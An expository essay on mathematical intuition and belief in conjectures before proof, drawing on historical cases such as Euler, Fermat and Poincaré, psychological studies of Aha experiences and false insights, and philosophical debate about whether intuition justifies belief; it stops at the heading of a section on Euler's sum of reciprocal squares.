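# Intuition Before Proof in Mathematics and Science

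## What it means to believe a conjecture without a proof

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone thinks is true but nobody has yet proved. Mathematics has many conjectures, and the people who work on one are often fairly sure of the answer without a proof, sometimes for generations. Some of their confidence comes from calculations that anyone can repeat. Some comes from intuition, a sense that a statement is true that does not come from reasoning they can spell out. The same happens in science, where a physicist may feel sure of a theory before anyone has made the measurement that could support or refute it.

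Leonhard Euler's short 1732 paper, *Observations on a certain theorem of Fermat and on others*, discusses two claims that were believed without proof, one false and one true. Pierre de Fermat had claimed that every number in a certain infinite sequence is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. He admitted that he had no proof, but he did not doubt the claim. Euler showed that the sixth number in the sequence is not prime. In the same paper, Euler stated that if a prime p divides neither a nor b, then p divides a^(p−1) − b^(p−1). For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 2, then 81 − 16 = 65, which is 5 × 13. Euler wrote that he had no proof of this theorem but was "completely certain" of its truth, and he later proved it.

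### Three questions about a conjecture

It helps to ask separately whether a conjecture is true, whether a given person has good reason to believe it, and whether anyone has proved it.

A conjecture's truth depends on the numbers or shapes it describes, not on what anyone believes. Fermat was sure that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, but the claim was false even then.

Whether someone has good reason to believe a conjecture depends on the evidence they have at the time, so a person can have good reason to believe a false one. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the disc into regions. If no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, one point gives 1 region, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Nearly everyone expects 32 next, and someone who has only counted up to five points has good reason to. But six,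 seven and eight points give 31, 57 and 99, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld.

A statement can also be true when the evidence for it is thin. In a paper submitted in 2002, the mathematician Vašek Chvátal proposed a generalisation of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, calling the conjecture rash and his evidence for it meagre. Xiaomin Chen proved it in September 2003, before the paper came out. Aberdein (2019) uses this case in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* to illustrate the difference between having evidence, as Chvátal did, and having a proof, as Chen did. Only people who heard about Chen's proof gained a better reason to believe the conjecture. Someone who had read only Chvátal's first draft still had just his meagre evidence, while someone who learned of the proof from a reliable colleague had excellent reason to believe the conjecture without having followed any of the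 argument.

A correct proof from true assumptions guarantees that a statement is true, though people sometimes mistake a faulty argument for a proof. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms that a mechanical procedure can list, some arithmetical truths have no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, by the philosopher Alan Baker, points out that a truth with no proof in one system may have one in another. Gödel therefore did not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though readers often think he did.

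### Why checking cases is not enough

Fermat's sequence consists of the numbers 2^(2^m) + 1, where m is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first five are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, and all are prime. In Euler's day a mathematician could confirm this by looking them up in a printed table of primes, but the table stopped at 100,000 and the next number in the sequence is 4,294,967,297. Euler reported that he found a divisor, 641, after many days of thought. A reader can check his result with one multiplication, since the other factor is 6,700,417.

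The episode shows why checking cases can refute a statement about all whole numbers but can't prove it. A single counterexample, one case in which the statement fails, is enough to refute it. However many cases someone checks, infinitely many remain. One example proves a statement that a number with some property exists, but no finite amount of failed searching refutes it. If a statement covers only finitely many cases, such as all the even numbers below a thousand, checking every one of them is a proof.

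Euler later suffered the same fate as Fermat. He conjectured that for any n above 2, at least n separate nth powers must go into a sum that is itself an nth power, so that it would take at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power. The conjecture outlived him by almost two centuries. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, refuted it in two sentences, after a search on a CDC 6600 computer:

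27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224.

Small numbers are also a poor sample because there are few of them and a great many patterns have to share them, so some patterns will agree in their first few cases by coincidence. Guy (1988) made this point and collected 35 patterns that the early cases suggest.

An argument can settle infinitely many cases if it does not depend on the particular case. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which is twice (a + b + 1) and therefore even. Because a and b can be any whole numbers, the argument covers every pair of odd numbers.

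### Heuristic arguments and degrees of confidence

Mathematicians can support a conjecture with more than a bare feeling before they have a proof. Non-deductive evidence is any reason to believe a mathematical statement that falls short of a proof. It includes checked cases, analogies with known results, and heuristic arguments, which make a statement likely but contain a step nobody has justified. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much such evidence can justify.

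Most mathematicians believe, for example, that π is "normal", which means that every string of digits turns up in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random: each single digit a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Nobody can prove this, or even rule out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point onward. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that any bias in the digits would have a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias plain within the first million digits, where there is no sign of one.

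Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France, acknowledges that this falls far short of a proof. Neither step has a justification beyond experience, and he thinks the second is weaker. To show why, he cites the number e^(π√163), which is approximately 262537412640768743.99999999999925. Someone who had computed only the first twelve decimal places would see only nines and reasonably conclude that the number is whole. A pattern that holds for twelve places and then stops is hard to explain, but this one arises because the number is the sum of 640,320^3, 744 and some further terms that are extremely small. Gowers still believes that π is normal, because a failure there would need a pattern that starts late, which he finds much harder to imagine than one that ends late.

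A person's credence in a conjecture is how confident they are that it is true, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it fair to stake nine pounds to win one has a credence of 0.9. The probability describes the person, since the conjecture itself is already either true or false. Mathematicians rarely give figures. They say "probably" or "almost certainly", and Gowers suspects they would turn these words into betting odds if pressed. In 2023 he reported that his colleagues were extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and slightly less confident of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed. Both were still open then. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is about the solution of the Riemann hypothesis with artificial intelligence.

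Euler also expressed different degrees of confidence in his 1732 paper. He was completely certain of the theorem about a^(p−1) − b^(p−1), but would only "venture to assert" his list of the exponents n up to 50 for which 2^n − 1 is prime. (He stated it in terms of the perfect numbers that such primes generate.) The list wrongly includes 41 and 47, since 13,367 divides 2^41 − 1 and 2,351 divides 2^47 − 1.

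### Proof and formal proof

A proof is a chain of written steps, each of which others can check, leading from accepted assumptions to the statement. This definition doesn't specify how small the steps must be. In practice, according to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), mathematicians count as a proof a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. The defence of this loose-sounding standard is that a reader can ask why any step holds, and the author can keep adding smaller steps until, in principle, the chain reaches the axioms, the basic assumptions of the subject.

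Mathematicians seldom write out their proofs in full. Gowers compares the justifications in research articles to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a complete version exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who wrote out complete, machine-checkable proofs of three established results (the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem and the Jordan curve theorem) found gaps in each of the earlier proofs and were able to fill them.

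A formal proof is a proof written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Avigad (2023) recounts in *Mathematics and the formal turn* that logicians have known since the early twentieth century that definitions and proofs can be expressed in systems with a precise grammar and fixed rules. Proof-checking programs made this practical. Mathematicians most often use one called Lean.

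In Lean, a person or an AI system writes both a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) explains, the file fails if a step lacks a justification or applies a known result to a case that does not meet its conditions. An author can mark a step as missing, but Lean then records that the theorem depends on the missing step. Even n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n need separate treatment. For whole numbers, the first follows directly from Lean's definition of addition, while the second takes a short proof by induction. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of many theorems that the kernel has already checked. The kernel does not test whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

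### How people find results and how they justify them

A finished proof usually reveals little about how anyone came to think of the theorem. Euler's paper does not explain how he became certain of his, but this does not weaken the proof he found later, whose validity depends only on its steps. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague, rarely follows the route that logic prescribes, and may skip whole groups of steps that a full account would need. When people present their thinking to others, they put it into a different form, which he called a rational reconstruction. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the same mathematician presents it in public. He called the finding the context of discovery and the presenting the context of justification, terms philosophers of science now use for this contrast,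 and he assigned discovery to psychology.

Philosophers had already separated the generation of ideas from their validation in the nineteenth century, and Karl Popper drew a similar line in 1934. Some scholars later attacked the distinction because they thought it a mistake to judge the content of science while ignoring the history that produced it. Reichenbach's own version is also ambiguous. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach's context of justification is largely descriptive because it covers the argument as the scientist presents it, which may contain logical errors and fail to justify anything.

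Much of the trouble disappears if one treats the distinction as two questions about any claim, how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified. Aufrecht quotes this version from Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer. A mathematician's report of a sudden conviction in the middle of the night explains how they came to accept a claim, but a separate argument is needed to show whether the conviction also helps justify it.

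### Why mathematicians have to judge what they cannot prove

Gowers explains that research mathematicians cannot avoid having opinions about unproved statements. Solving a problem takes a lot of time, so they must choose among problems, and the choice depends on which statements are likely to be true, which are likely to have a proof within reach, and which would have interesting consequences. Supervisors make the same choice for their students. A doctoral problem has to be open but likely to be solved within a few years, and supervisors must judge that likelihood without proof.

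The need to judge what is likely to be true before proving it is even greater within a single problem. A common way to prove that P implies Q is to find an intermediate statement R, then prove that P implies R and that R implies Q. For example, let P be "p is a prime above 3" and Q be "24 divides p² − 1". One candidate for R is that neither 2 nor 3 divides p. This works because p − 1 and p + 1 are then consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product, p² − 1, is a multiple of 8. One of them is also a multiple of 3. Another candidate for R is that p is one more or one less than a power of 2, which is true for 5 and 7 but false for 11. Anyone who tried to derive this from P would be trying to prove something false, but its failure would not be evidence against Q.

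With real problems there may be several candidates for R, each of which could take months to prove or refute. The mathematician has to choose which to try, and then keep deciding whether to continue, which requires some estimate of what is likely to be true. A wrong estimate can still lead to useful work. Early in his career Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a statement about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, that would have solved a famous problem. Then someone found an ingenious counterexample, but some of the ideas from the failed attempt proved extremely useful to him on other problems.

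Estimates of whether a conjecture is true matter even in work that a computer checks from end to end. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x times y equals y times x, and determined for every ordered pair whether a multiplication table that obeys the first law must also obey the second. The proof checker Lean verified all 22,028,942 answers. When the researchers considered only finite tables, they could not answer one question and its mirror image. They tentatively conjecture that the answer is no, meaning that some finite table obeys the first law and breaks the second. Anyone who agrees would next search for such a table.

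## How the feeling has been studied in interviews and experiments

Mathematicians rely on a sense of what is likely to be true when they choose what to work on. They have described this sense in essays, questionnaires and interviews, but nobody counted how often it was wrong. Psychologists have produced a similar feeling in the laboratory by giving people short puzzles and asking how the answer came to them, and they did count how often it was wrong. However, the participants were mostly students and volunteers, and the puzzles were mostly word games and magic tricks, so the results may not apply to mathematicians doing research.

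### What mathematicians report

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *L’Invention Mathématique* (1908), described how he discovered a class of functions he named Fuchsian. These functions keep their values under a large family of transformations, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when the angle grows by a full turn. Poincaré spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that some exist.

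Soon afterwards Poincaré left Caen for a geological excursion. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus at Coutances, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which many parallels to a line pass through a single point. He took his seat and went on with a conversation. He had not checked the idea, but he "felt a perfect certainty", and he verified it when he returned to Caen.

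Two more ideas came to Poincaré in the same way, one on a walk by the sea and one in the street during his military service. He thought the feeling of certainty was usually correct, but warned that "often this feeling deceives us without being any the less vivid", and that mathematicians find out only when they try to construct the proof. He had noticed such errors especially with ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

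Poincaré supposed that the mind unconsciously combines ideas in great numbers, and that only the combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. As support, he observed that ideas that felt right but turned out to be false would almost always have been elegant if they had been true. If he was right, the feeling responds to elegance, and it is a guide to truth only to the extent that elegant ideas are true.

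Poincaré described his successes in detail but gave no example of a time the feeling deceived him. Questionnaires of the period also left out failures. Jacques Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, reviewed two of them. The mathematician Edmond Maillet had asked colleagues whether they ever solved problems in dreams, and most of the 69 who answered had never had a mathematical dream or had dreamed nonsense. The journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* then sent out just over thirty questions, on topics ranging from noise and the weather to the origin of the respondent's chief discoveries. Hadamard objected that nobody had asked about failures, though he suspected that only first-rate mathematicians would dare to describe theirs. His own later questions to eminent colleagues also left out failures.

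Hadamard described a case from his own life. When a noise woke him abruptly, he immediately had a solution he had long been looking for, in a direction quite different from any he had tried. He also admitted, in a remark from his book reproduced on the website Today in Science History, that he made many more errors than his students did, but always corrected them so that no trace remained in the final result. Because such errors are removed before publication, the published literature can't show how often a feeling of certainty turned out to be wrong.

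The mathematics educator Leone Burton (1999), in *Why is Intuition so Important to Mathematicians but Missing from Mathematics Education?*, reported on interviews with seventy research mathematicians. She asked each of them to talk about a problem of their choice, how they knew when they had reached an important point, and whether they were often mistaken. If someone never mentioned intuition or insight, she asked why not. Fewer than five denied outright that intuition has a place in mathematics, and 83% recognised something important that one might call intuition, insight or, less often, instinct. Her prompting may have raised that figure a little. The mathematicians also meant different things by the words. For one, insight was a flash, while intuition was murkier and developed over time because the mathematician modified it whenever it turned out to be false.

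The mathematicians Burton interviewed knew that the feeling could mislead them. One, who woke up with solutions in the morning, said that these had not yet been incorrect, but then weakened the claim to "More often than not I'm right". Another called insight a short cut and said "Often you can't trust it!" The women raised such doubts more than the men did, and one of them said that she did not trust her own intuition and thought of other people as the intuitive mathematicians. Another interviewee described feeling euphoric on solving something and going out to enjoy the happiness without checking whether the solution was right. Most attributed their intuitions to knowledge and experience, but none spoke of trying to make them more reliable.

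Alexandra Van-Quynh (2015), in *A Phenomenological Approach to the Intuitive Aspect of Mathematical Practice*, asked university mathematicians in several fields written questions, though she did not report how many replied. Her respondents sounded much surer than Burton's. One always trusted intuition because it was the only way to do anything really new, and another had "flawless confidence" in the goal before knowing how to reach it. But all of them said they were confident a statement was true only once they had a rigorous proof. These attitudes are consistent if trusting an intuition means being willing to spend months on it, which requires far less than certainty.

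Van-Quynh also asked her respondents how they judged a new result. Before they had a full proof, they looked for simplicity, a good fit with what they already knew, and signs that the result generalised a familiar one. One expected a correct idea to lead to a run of small miracles, each deepening the result, and took their absence as a sign of a mistake. These are plausible signs of truth, but the survey can't show how well they work. Van-Quynh and her respondents had agreed to use "intuition" for the immediate cognition of a truth, so the survey excluded false intuitions by definition.

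### Puzzles and the Aha experience

An Aha experience is the sudden, pleasant sense of having found the answer, usually with a feeling of certainty. It is narrower than what Burton's mathematicians meant by intuition, since a hunch can also grow slowly, but it is easier to study because a person can say exactly when it happened. In a typical experiment, participants solve puzzles and report whether each answer arrived all at once or in steps. The researcher, who knows the answers, can then compare how often each kind of solution is correct.

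Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, compared the accuracy of answers that people attributed to insight and to analysis on four kinds of puzzle. In one, participants saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that makes a compound with each of them (here "apple"). The others were anagrams, scrambled images of objects, and rebuses, which represent a familiar phrase through the arrangement of words or symbols. The insight answers were more accurate in all four experiments. On the three-word puzzles, 94% of them were correct, against 78% of the analytic answers. Carola Salvi, the lead author, had suspected that the reputation of sudden insight might rest on people's habit of reporting the insights that worked and neglecting the rest, as she said in Frank Otto's article *Trust Your Aha!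 Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, published by a co-author's university.

Salvi and colleagues proposed an explanation that matters for applying the findings to mathematics. They suggested that an insight enters consciousness only when the unconscious work behind it is complete, so a person has either the whole answer or none. Someone who reasons consciously always has a partial answer and can guess when time runs out. The participants had only 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle. Otto reported that 34% of the answers to the word puzzles given in the last five seconds were wrong, against 10% of the quicker ones, and that most of the late wrong answers came from analysis.

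The experiments compared insight with analysis that a deadline had often cut short. Mathematicians can take years, and an analysis they have finished and checked is a proof. The result is therefore at most a reason to prefer a flash of insight to a hurried argument, not to a proof.

Other researchers have found the same advantage with different puzzles. Ishikawa, Toshima and Mogi (2019), in *How and When?*, showed ten adults black-and-white blotches that gradually turned into a recognisable photograph. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports on more than 400 people who solved three sorts of word puzzle, including TriBond, in which the solver finds what three things have in common. Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson (2022), in *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving*, used sums made of matchsticks. In one, the solver has to correct VI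 = VI + I by moving a single match. (Moving the upright match from the plus sign to the second VI gives VI = VII − I.) They also tabulated earlier results, including those of Salvi and colleagues for the anagrams and rebuses.

| Puzzle | Study | Correct with insight or Aha | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pictures | Ishikawa and colleagues | 98% | 90% |
| Anagrams | Salvi and colleagues | 98% | 92% |
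| Three-word puzzles | Salvi and colleagues | 94% | 78% |
| Rebuses | Salvi and colleagues | 79% | 63% |
| Scrambled images | Salvi and colleagues | 78% | 42% |
| Matchstick sums, no hint | Strickland and colleagues | 76% | 59% |
| TriBond | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 38% | 19% |

In every row, answers that came by insight were right more often than answers reached by steps. The matchstick difference was not statistically significant, but only 46 people worked without a hint, on six sums each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. For someone deciding whether to trust an Aha experience, the middle column matters more. Answers that came with the feeling were correct 98% of the time for anagrams but 38% of the time for TriBond. Sudden answers in TriBond were wrong more often than right, even though they were twice as likely to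 be right as answers reached by steps.

### False insights

A false insight is an Aha experience that comes with a wrong answer. The Gestalt psychologists, who founded this field of research in the early twentieth century, believed that insight means coming to see a problem's proper structure. They thought this would always produce the right answer, which ruled out false insights. Later researchers often discarded the wrong answers in their data, so false insights received little attention.

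Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, studied wrong solutions as well as correct ones. They showed seventy undergraduates short films of a professional magician and asked how each trick worked. After proposing a solution, participants rated how far they had had an Aha experience on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody told them whether they were right. They produced 1,778 solutions to 35 tricks, 654 correct and 1,124 wrong. Correct solutions had the higher average rating, about 67 against 52, but 417 of the wrong solutions were rated higher than the average correct one.

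If about half of the 654 correct solutions came with an Aha experience stronger than the average for correct solutions, there were about 330 strong Aha experiences with right answers and 417 with wrong ones. By this rough estimate, about 44% of the solutions with a strong Aha experience were correct, compared with about 37% of all solutions. The feeling therefore carried some information. But the tricks were hard and most ideas about them were wrong, so even a solution with a strong Aha experience was more likely to be wrong than right.

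Danek and Wiley also tested whether true and false insights feel different. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were associated with the Aha experience whether the answer was right or wrong. Relief was associated with it only for correct answers and surprise only for wrong ones, but both effects were small. Participants' certainty averaged 71 for correct answers and 56 for wrong ones. Some of the link between certainty and the Aha experience comes from the instructions, because participants had been told that an Aha moment leaves people relatively confident without having to check.

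The type of problem makes a difference too. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, gave 193 students three-word puzzles, riddles and logic problems. In one riddle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must say when they covered half of it. Many people say day 30, but the answer is day 59. In one of the logic problems, the solver must sort two heavy coins from two light ones with two weighings on a balance, which people usually work out in steps.

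Students who reported stronger Aha experiences on the riddles also tended to solve more of them, with a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.41 for the three-word puzzles but only 0.02 for the stepwise problems. These correlations compare one student with another, so they don't show how far to trust a particular answer. Still, the stepwise result makes it harder to apply the puzzle findings to mathematics, where a long argument has many steps and an Aha experience usually concerns only one of them.

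Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, produced false insights on purpose. In their first experiment, 150 psychology students studied lists of ten related words and solved four anagrams after each list. For example, a list containing "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling" was followed by an anagram of "endanger", arranged to look as much as possible like "gardener", which differs by one letter. Participants gave a wrong answer and reported an Aha experience on 37% of these misleading anagrams, against 7% to 9% of the other kinds. The false insights felt almost as strong as the correct ones, averaging 5.8 against 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

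Participants could have caught the mistake by counting the letters, though the anagram disappeared once they pressed a key to answer. The experiment shows that the feeling of having found the answer can come largely from what a person has recently been thinking about. Grimmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people read statements containing a scrambled word. When unscrambling the word gave them an Aha experience, they were more likely to judge the statement true, although the word had no bearing on its truth. The feeling was a correct response to unscrambling the word, but people took it as evidence that the statement was true.

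People may also hold on to a wrong answer that came with a strong feeling. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, gave 160 Russian speakers 55 rebuses each. After rating their Aha experience from 1 to 7, participants saw the correct solution and said whether theirs matched it. In the 269 cases where they marked a wrong answer as right, the average Aha rating was 3.29, compared with 2.44 when they admitted their mistake.

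Participants gave the ratings before they saw the solution, so the feeling did not come from defending their answer. But the feeling may not have caused the stubbornness, because an answer close enough to the right phrase to pass as a match may also have felt better from the start. The ratings were also low in both groups, so this is weak evidence about people who feel strongly convinced.

Moroshkina and colleagues think the Aha experience comes from a puzzle suddenly becoming easier. A person judges a puzzle to be hard, finds a way of looking at it that makes the answer come faster than expected, and feels the difference as pleasure and confidence. Their data fit this account, since among correctly solved rebuses, those with stronger Aha ratings also showed a larger drop in perceived difficulty. On this account, the feeling tends to accompany correct answers because they usually make a puzzle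 easier, but it misleads when something else, such as a list of gardening words, makes a wrong answer come easily.

### How far a puzzle resembles a conjecture

The puzzles reproduce the central feature of Poincaré's story. An answer comes suddenly, and the person feels sure of it before checking, though it may turn out to be wrong. The same thing happens when people extend a pattern from small cases. Someone who has seen 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions in a circle expects 32 for much the same reason that someone who has read a list of gardening words expects "gardener".

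In other respects, solving puzzles is not much like doing research. Puzzle makers choose problems that have an answer and that ordinary people can solve in seconds or minutes. The rebuses that Threadgold, Marsh and Ball (2018) tested on 170 people in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* are typical. Each has a single correct solution, which is a common British phrase, so "BUSINES" is "unfinished business". Solvers recognise the answer as a phrase they already know. A mathematician who has an idea about a conjecture has no set of possible answers in memory, and can't be sure that the statement is true or that anyone will ever prove it.

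Answers to word puzzles are also easier to check than mathematical conjectures. Once "apple" comes to mind, people can quickly see that "pineapple", "crab apple" and "apple sauce" are all familiar expressions, so much of their confidence may come from a check they hardly notice making. Goldbach's conjecture has no such quick check, and belief in it rests mostly on checked cases and on models of how primes behave.

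A mathematical insight is also often about whether a method will work, not whether a statement is true. Grimmer and colleagues mention Yitang Zhang, who in 2013 proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Zhang said of his key idea, "I immediately realized that it would work", and then needed months to show that it did. To create a similar situation in an experiment, researchers would have to ask experts which of several strategies will succeed, then wait for the result.

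The experiments are therefore most informative about small steps in mathematical work, such as seeing that two objects are the same or that a known technique applies. Poincaré's idea at Coutances was such a step, since he could verify it at his leisure once he was home. The experiments are much less informative about a settled conviction that a famous conjecture is true, which may involve no Aha experience. Moroshkina and colleagues note that some researchers doubt that the link between the Aha experience and accuracy holds outside the laboratory, even for ordinary problems.

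### Whether the feeling justifies belief

Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling of having an intuition is by itself a reason to believe it. According to phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to a person who has no grounds for doubting it, that person already has some justification for believing it. The rival view is that an intuition is only as trustworthy as the track record of the process that produced it.

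Elijah Chudnoff, in *In Search of Intuition*, gives an account of intuition that suits the first view. He compares two ways of coming to believe that someone else is on a beach, inferring it from fresh footprints and seeing the person. When you see the person, the fact is simply present to you, and you need no supporting reasons. Chudnoff thinks mathematics has the same contrast. You can prove by induction that every non-empty set of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has a smallest member. You can also picture the numbers in a line and see that, whichever ones you select, one must be furthest to the left. You then see for yourself that the statement is true, rather than accepting it on authority or following an argument to its conclusion.

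Chudnoff argues against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who identified intuitions with the products of fast, automatic and effortless thinking. That definition leaves out intuitions that take work. For example, it takes a little thought before it becomes obvious that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0. Chudnoff counts the result as an intuition because of how the statement then seems to the thinker, however long it took to get there.

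William D'Alessandro and Irma Stevens, in *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, define mature intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, insightful and reliable inference about some subject, where "reliable" means correct often enough to depend on in serious work. They agree with Chudnoff that some intuitions are hard-won, but they think the effort goes into the years of preparation, not the intuition itself. They also deny that any one feeling is essential. Some intuitions come with a sense of understanding, others feel like blind guesses, and they think an intuition could come with no feeling at all. However strong or certain an intuition feels, they argue, it may still be wrong.

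Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) take a position between the two. They suggest that people use the feeling of insight as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence, and that this habit is sensible only because answers that come with the feeling are more often correct.

The two views differ on the misleading anagrams. A student who has read about flowerpots and shovels may look at the scrambled letters and feel sure that the word is "gardener". A phenomenal conservative will say that the student has some justification for the answer but is mistaken, like someone taken in by an optical illusion. Someone who goes by track records will say that the student has little or none, because accepting a primed answer to this sort of anagram nearly always leads to a mistake. In one version of the experiment, participants found the right word for only 4% of the misleading anagrams.

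Phenomenal conservatives have a good reply to the existence of false insights. They never claimed that seemings are infallible, and people don't stop trusting their eyes because illusions exist. A student who learns how the experiment works also gains a reason to doubt the feeling, and on their view that reason can cancel the justification. But this reply does not explain why, before any such discovery, the feeling should count equally for a person whose feelings are usually right and one whose feelings are usually wrong. The Moroshkina result, though weak evidence, also suggests that a strong feeling may make people slower to accept correction. If it does, it interferes with the safeguard that conservatives rely on.

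The best argument for trusting what seems true comes from the foundations of mathematics. A reader ultimately accepts each step of a proof because it seems right, and the axioms have no proof at all. D'Alessandro and Stevens quote the logician Ernst Zermelo, who defended the axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory, as "intuitively evident and necessary for science". Checking an intuition against a proof therefore means trusting other intuitions. This is a strong reason to give some credit to what seems evident after careful thought. It gives much less support to a sudden conviction about an unproved conjecture, because mathematicians constantly test the evident steps and would soon notice if they led to contradictions.

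### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman also worked on this problem with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied fire commanders and admired their ability to make good decisions within seconds. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in confident judgments, and the two expected to disagree. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition is likely to be sound under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs the expert responds to go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They concluded that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

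These conditions help explain much of the laboratory evidence. Adults have spent their lives with words and find out at once whether a phrase is familiar, so it is not surprising that their insights on anagrams and three-word puzzles are often correct. Magicians exploit their audience's ordinary expectations, so experience misleads viewers, and Danek and Wiley's participants were wrong about the tricks nearly two times out of three. The misleading anagrams work similarly, because the word list creates an expectation that the next puzzle violates.

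Mathematics meets the first condition, stability, better than almost any other subject, because what is true of a number or a shape does not change. Whether it meets the second, feedback, depends on the kind of statement. A mathematician who guesses that a lemma will help prove a theorem may find a counterexample the same afternoon, and over a career this happens thousands of times. But a mathematician may get no feedback in a lifetime on a conjecture about all whole numbers. Euler never learned that his conjecture about sums of like powers was false. The same person can therefore have well-trained intuitions about lemmas and untrained ones about major open problems, and the two may feel alike.

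Intuition trained by feedback on some cases can also be wrong about others. D'Alessandro and Stevens mention students' belief that multiplication makes a number bigger, which they pick up from working with whole numbers but which fails when they multiply by a half. Similarly, Ramanujan's formula for counting primes matched the small numbers he knew but was wrong for larger ones.

Chudnoff discusses a more advanced example, a curve Giuseppe Peano constructed in 1890 that passes through every point of a flat surface. Almost everyone feels certain that a curve, which has no width, cannot do this. The mathematician Hans Hahn took such cases to show that intuition is wholly unreliable. Benoit Mandelbrot, known for his work on fractals, answered that people could train their intuition until Peano's curve no longer seemed strange.

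By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, Hahn was right to distrust intuition about curves like Peano's, because people's intuitions about curves come from lines they have drawn or seen, and those include nothing like Peano's curve. Mandelbrot was also right that working with many such curves would supply the missing feedback. Terence Tao, whom D'Alessandro and Stevens cite, describes a similar progression in mathematical education. Students begin with examples and vague notions, then learn to be rigorous, and finally return to intuition, which the rigorous theory now supports.

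The conditions favour the view that an intuition's worth depends on its record, since they don't include how certain a person feels. But they are hard to apply because mathematicians don't keep such a record. The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli, whose work D'Alessandro and Stevens summarise, offers a partial substitute. She accepts an appeal to intuition within a proof when mathematicians with the appropriate training share the intuition and can link it systematically to precise concepts and operations. Her examples are proofs about knots, where readers have to imagine deforming a loop of string. Agreement among trained people is evidence that the intuition comes from their training rather than from one person's quirk. But it is weaker evidence when none of them has had feedback, because a whole profession can share an expectation that comes from looking only at small numbers.

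Mathematicians could study the feeling more directly by writing down each strong conviction on the day it comes, along with how likely they think it is to be true, and scoring it once someone settles the question. Poincaré did something like this informally when he noticed that the ideas he had in bed failed more often. The scores would be most useful for modest statements that mathematicians settle within months. Famous conjectures would produce few scores, so mathematicians would have to rely on whatever other evidence there was.

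## Euler's sum of the reciprocal squares

In the third century BC, Archimedes wrote to the scholar Eratosthenes about finding geometrical results by imagining shapes on a balance. In *Method concerning mechanical theorems*, he compared a region that a straight line cuts off from a parabola with the triangle that has the same base and height. He drew a larger triangle around the region, treated both as made up of parallel lines, and showed that each line of the large triangle balances the matching line of the region when that line hangs at the far end of the beam. The whole triangle must then balance the whole region. The triangle's centre of gravity lies a third of the way along its arm, so the triangle is three times as heavy as the region. It is also four times the size of the small triangle, so the region is 4/3 of the small triangle. Archimedes wrote that this kind of study "does not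 furnish demonstration", and he also gave a geometrical proof. He valued the balance because a proof is easier to find when you know what to prove. In the same letter, which MacTutor's *Archimedes on mechanical and geometric methods* reproduces in an older translation, he gave Democritus no small share of the credit for stating the volume of a cone before Eudoxus proved it.

Euler first found the sum of the reciprocal squares, his most famous early result, by a method that was not a proof either, and he published proofs about eight years later.

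### The derivation

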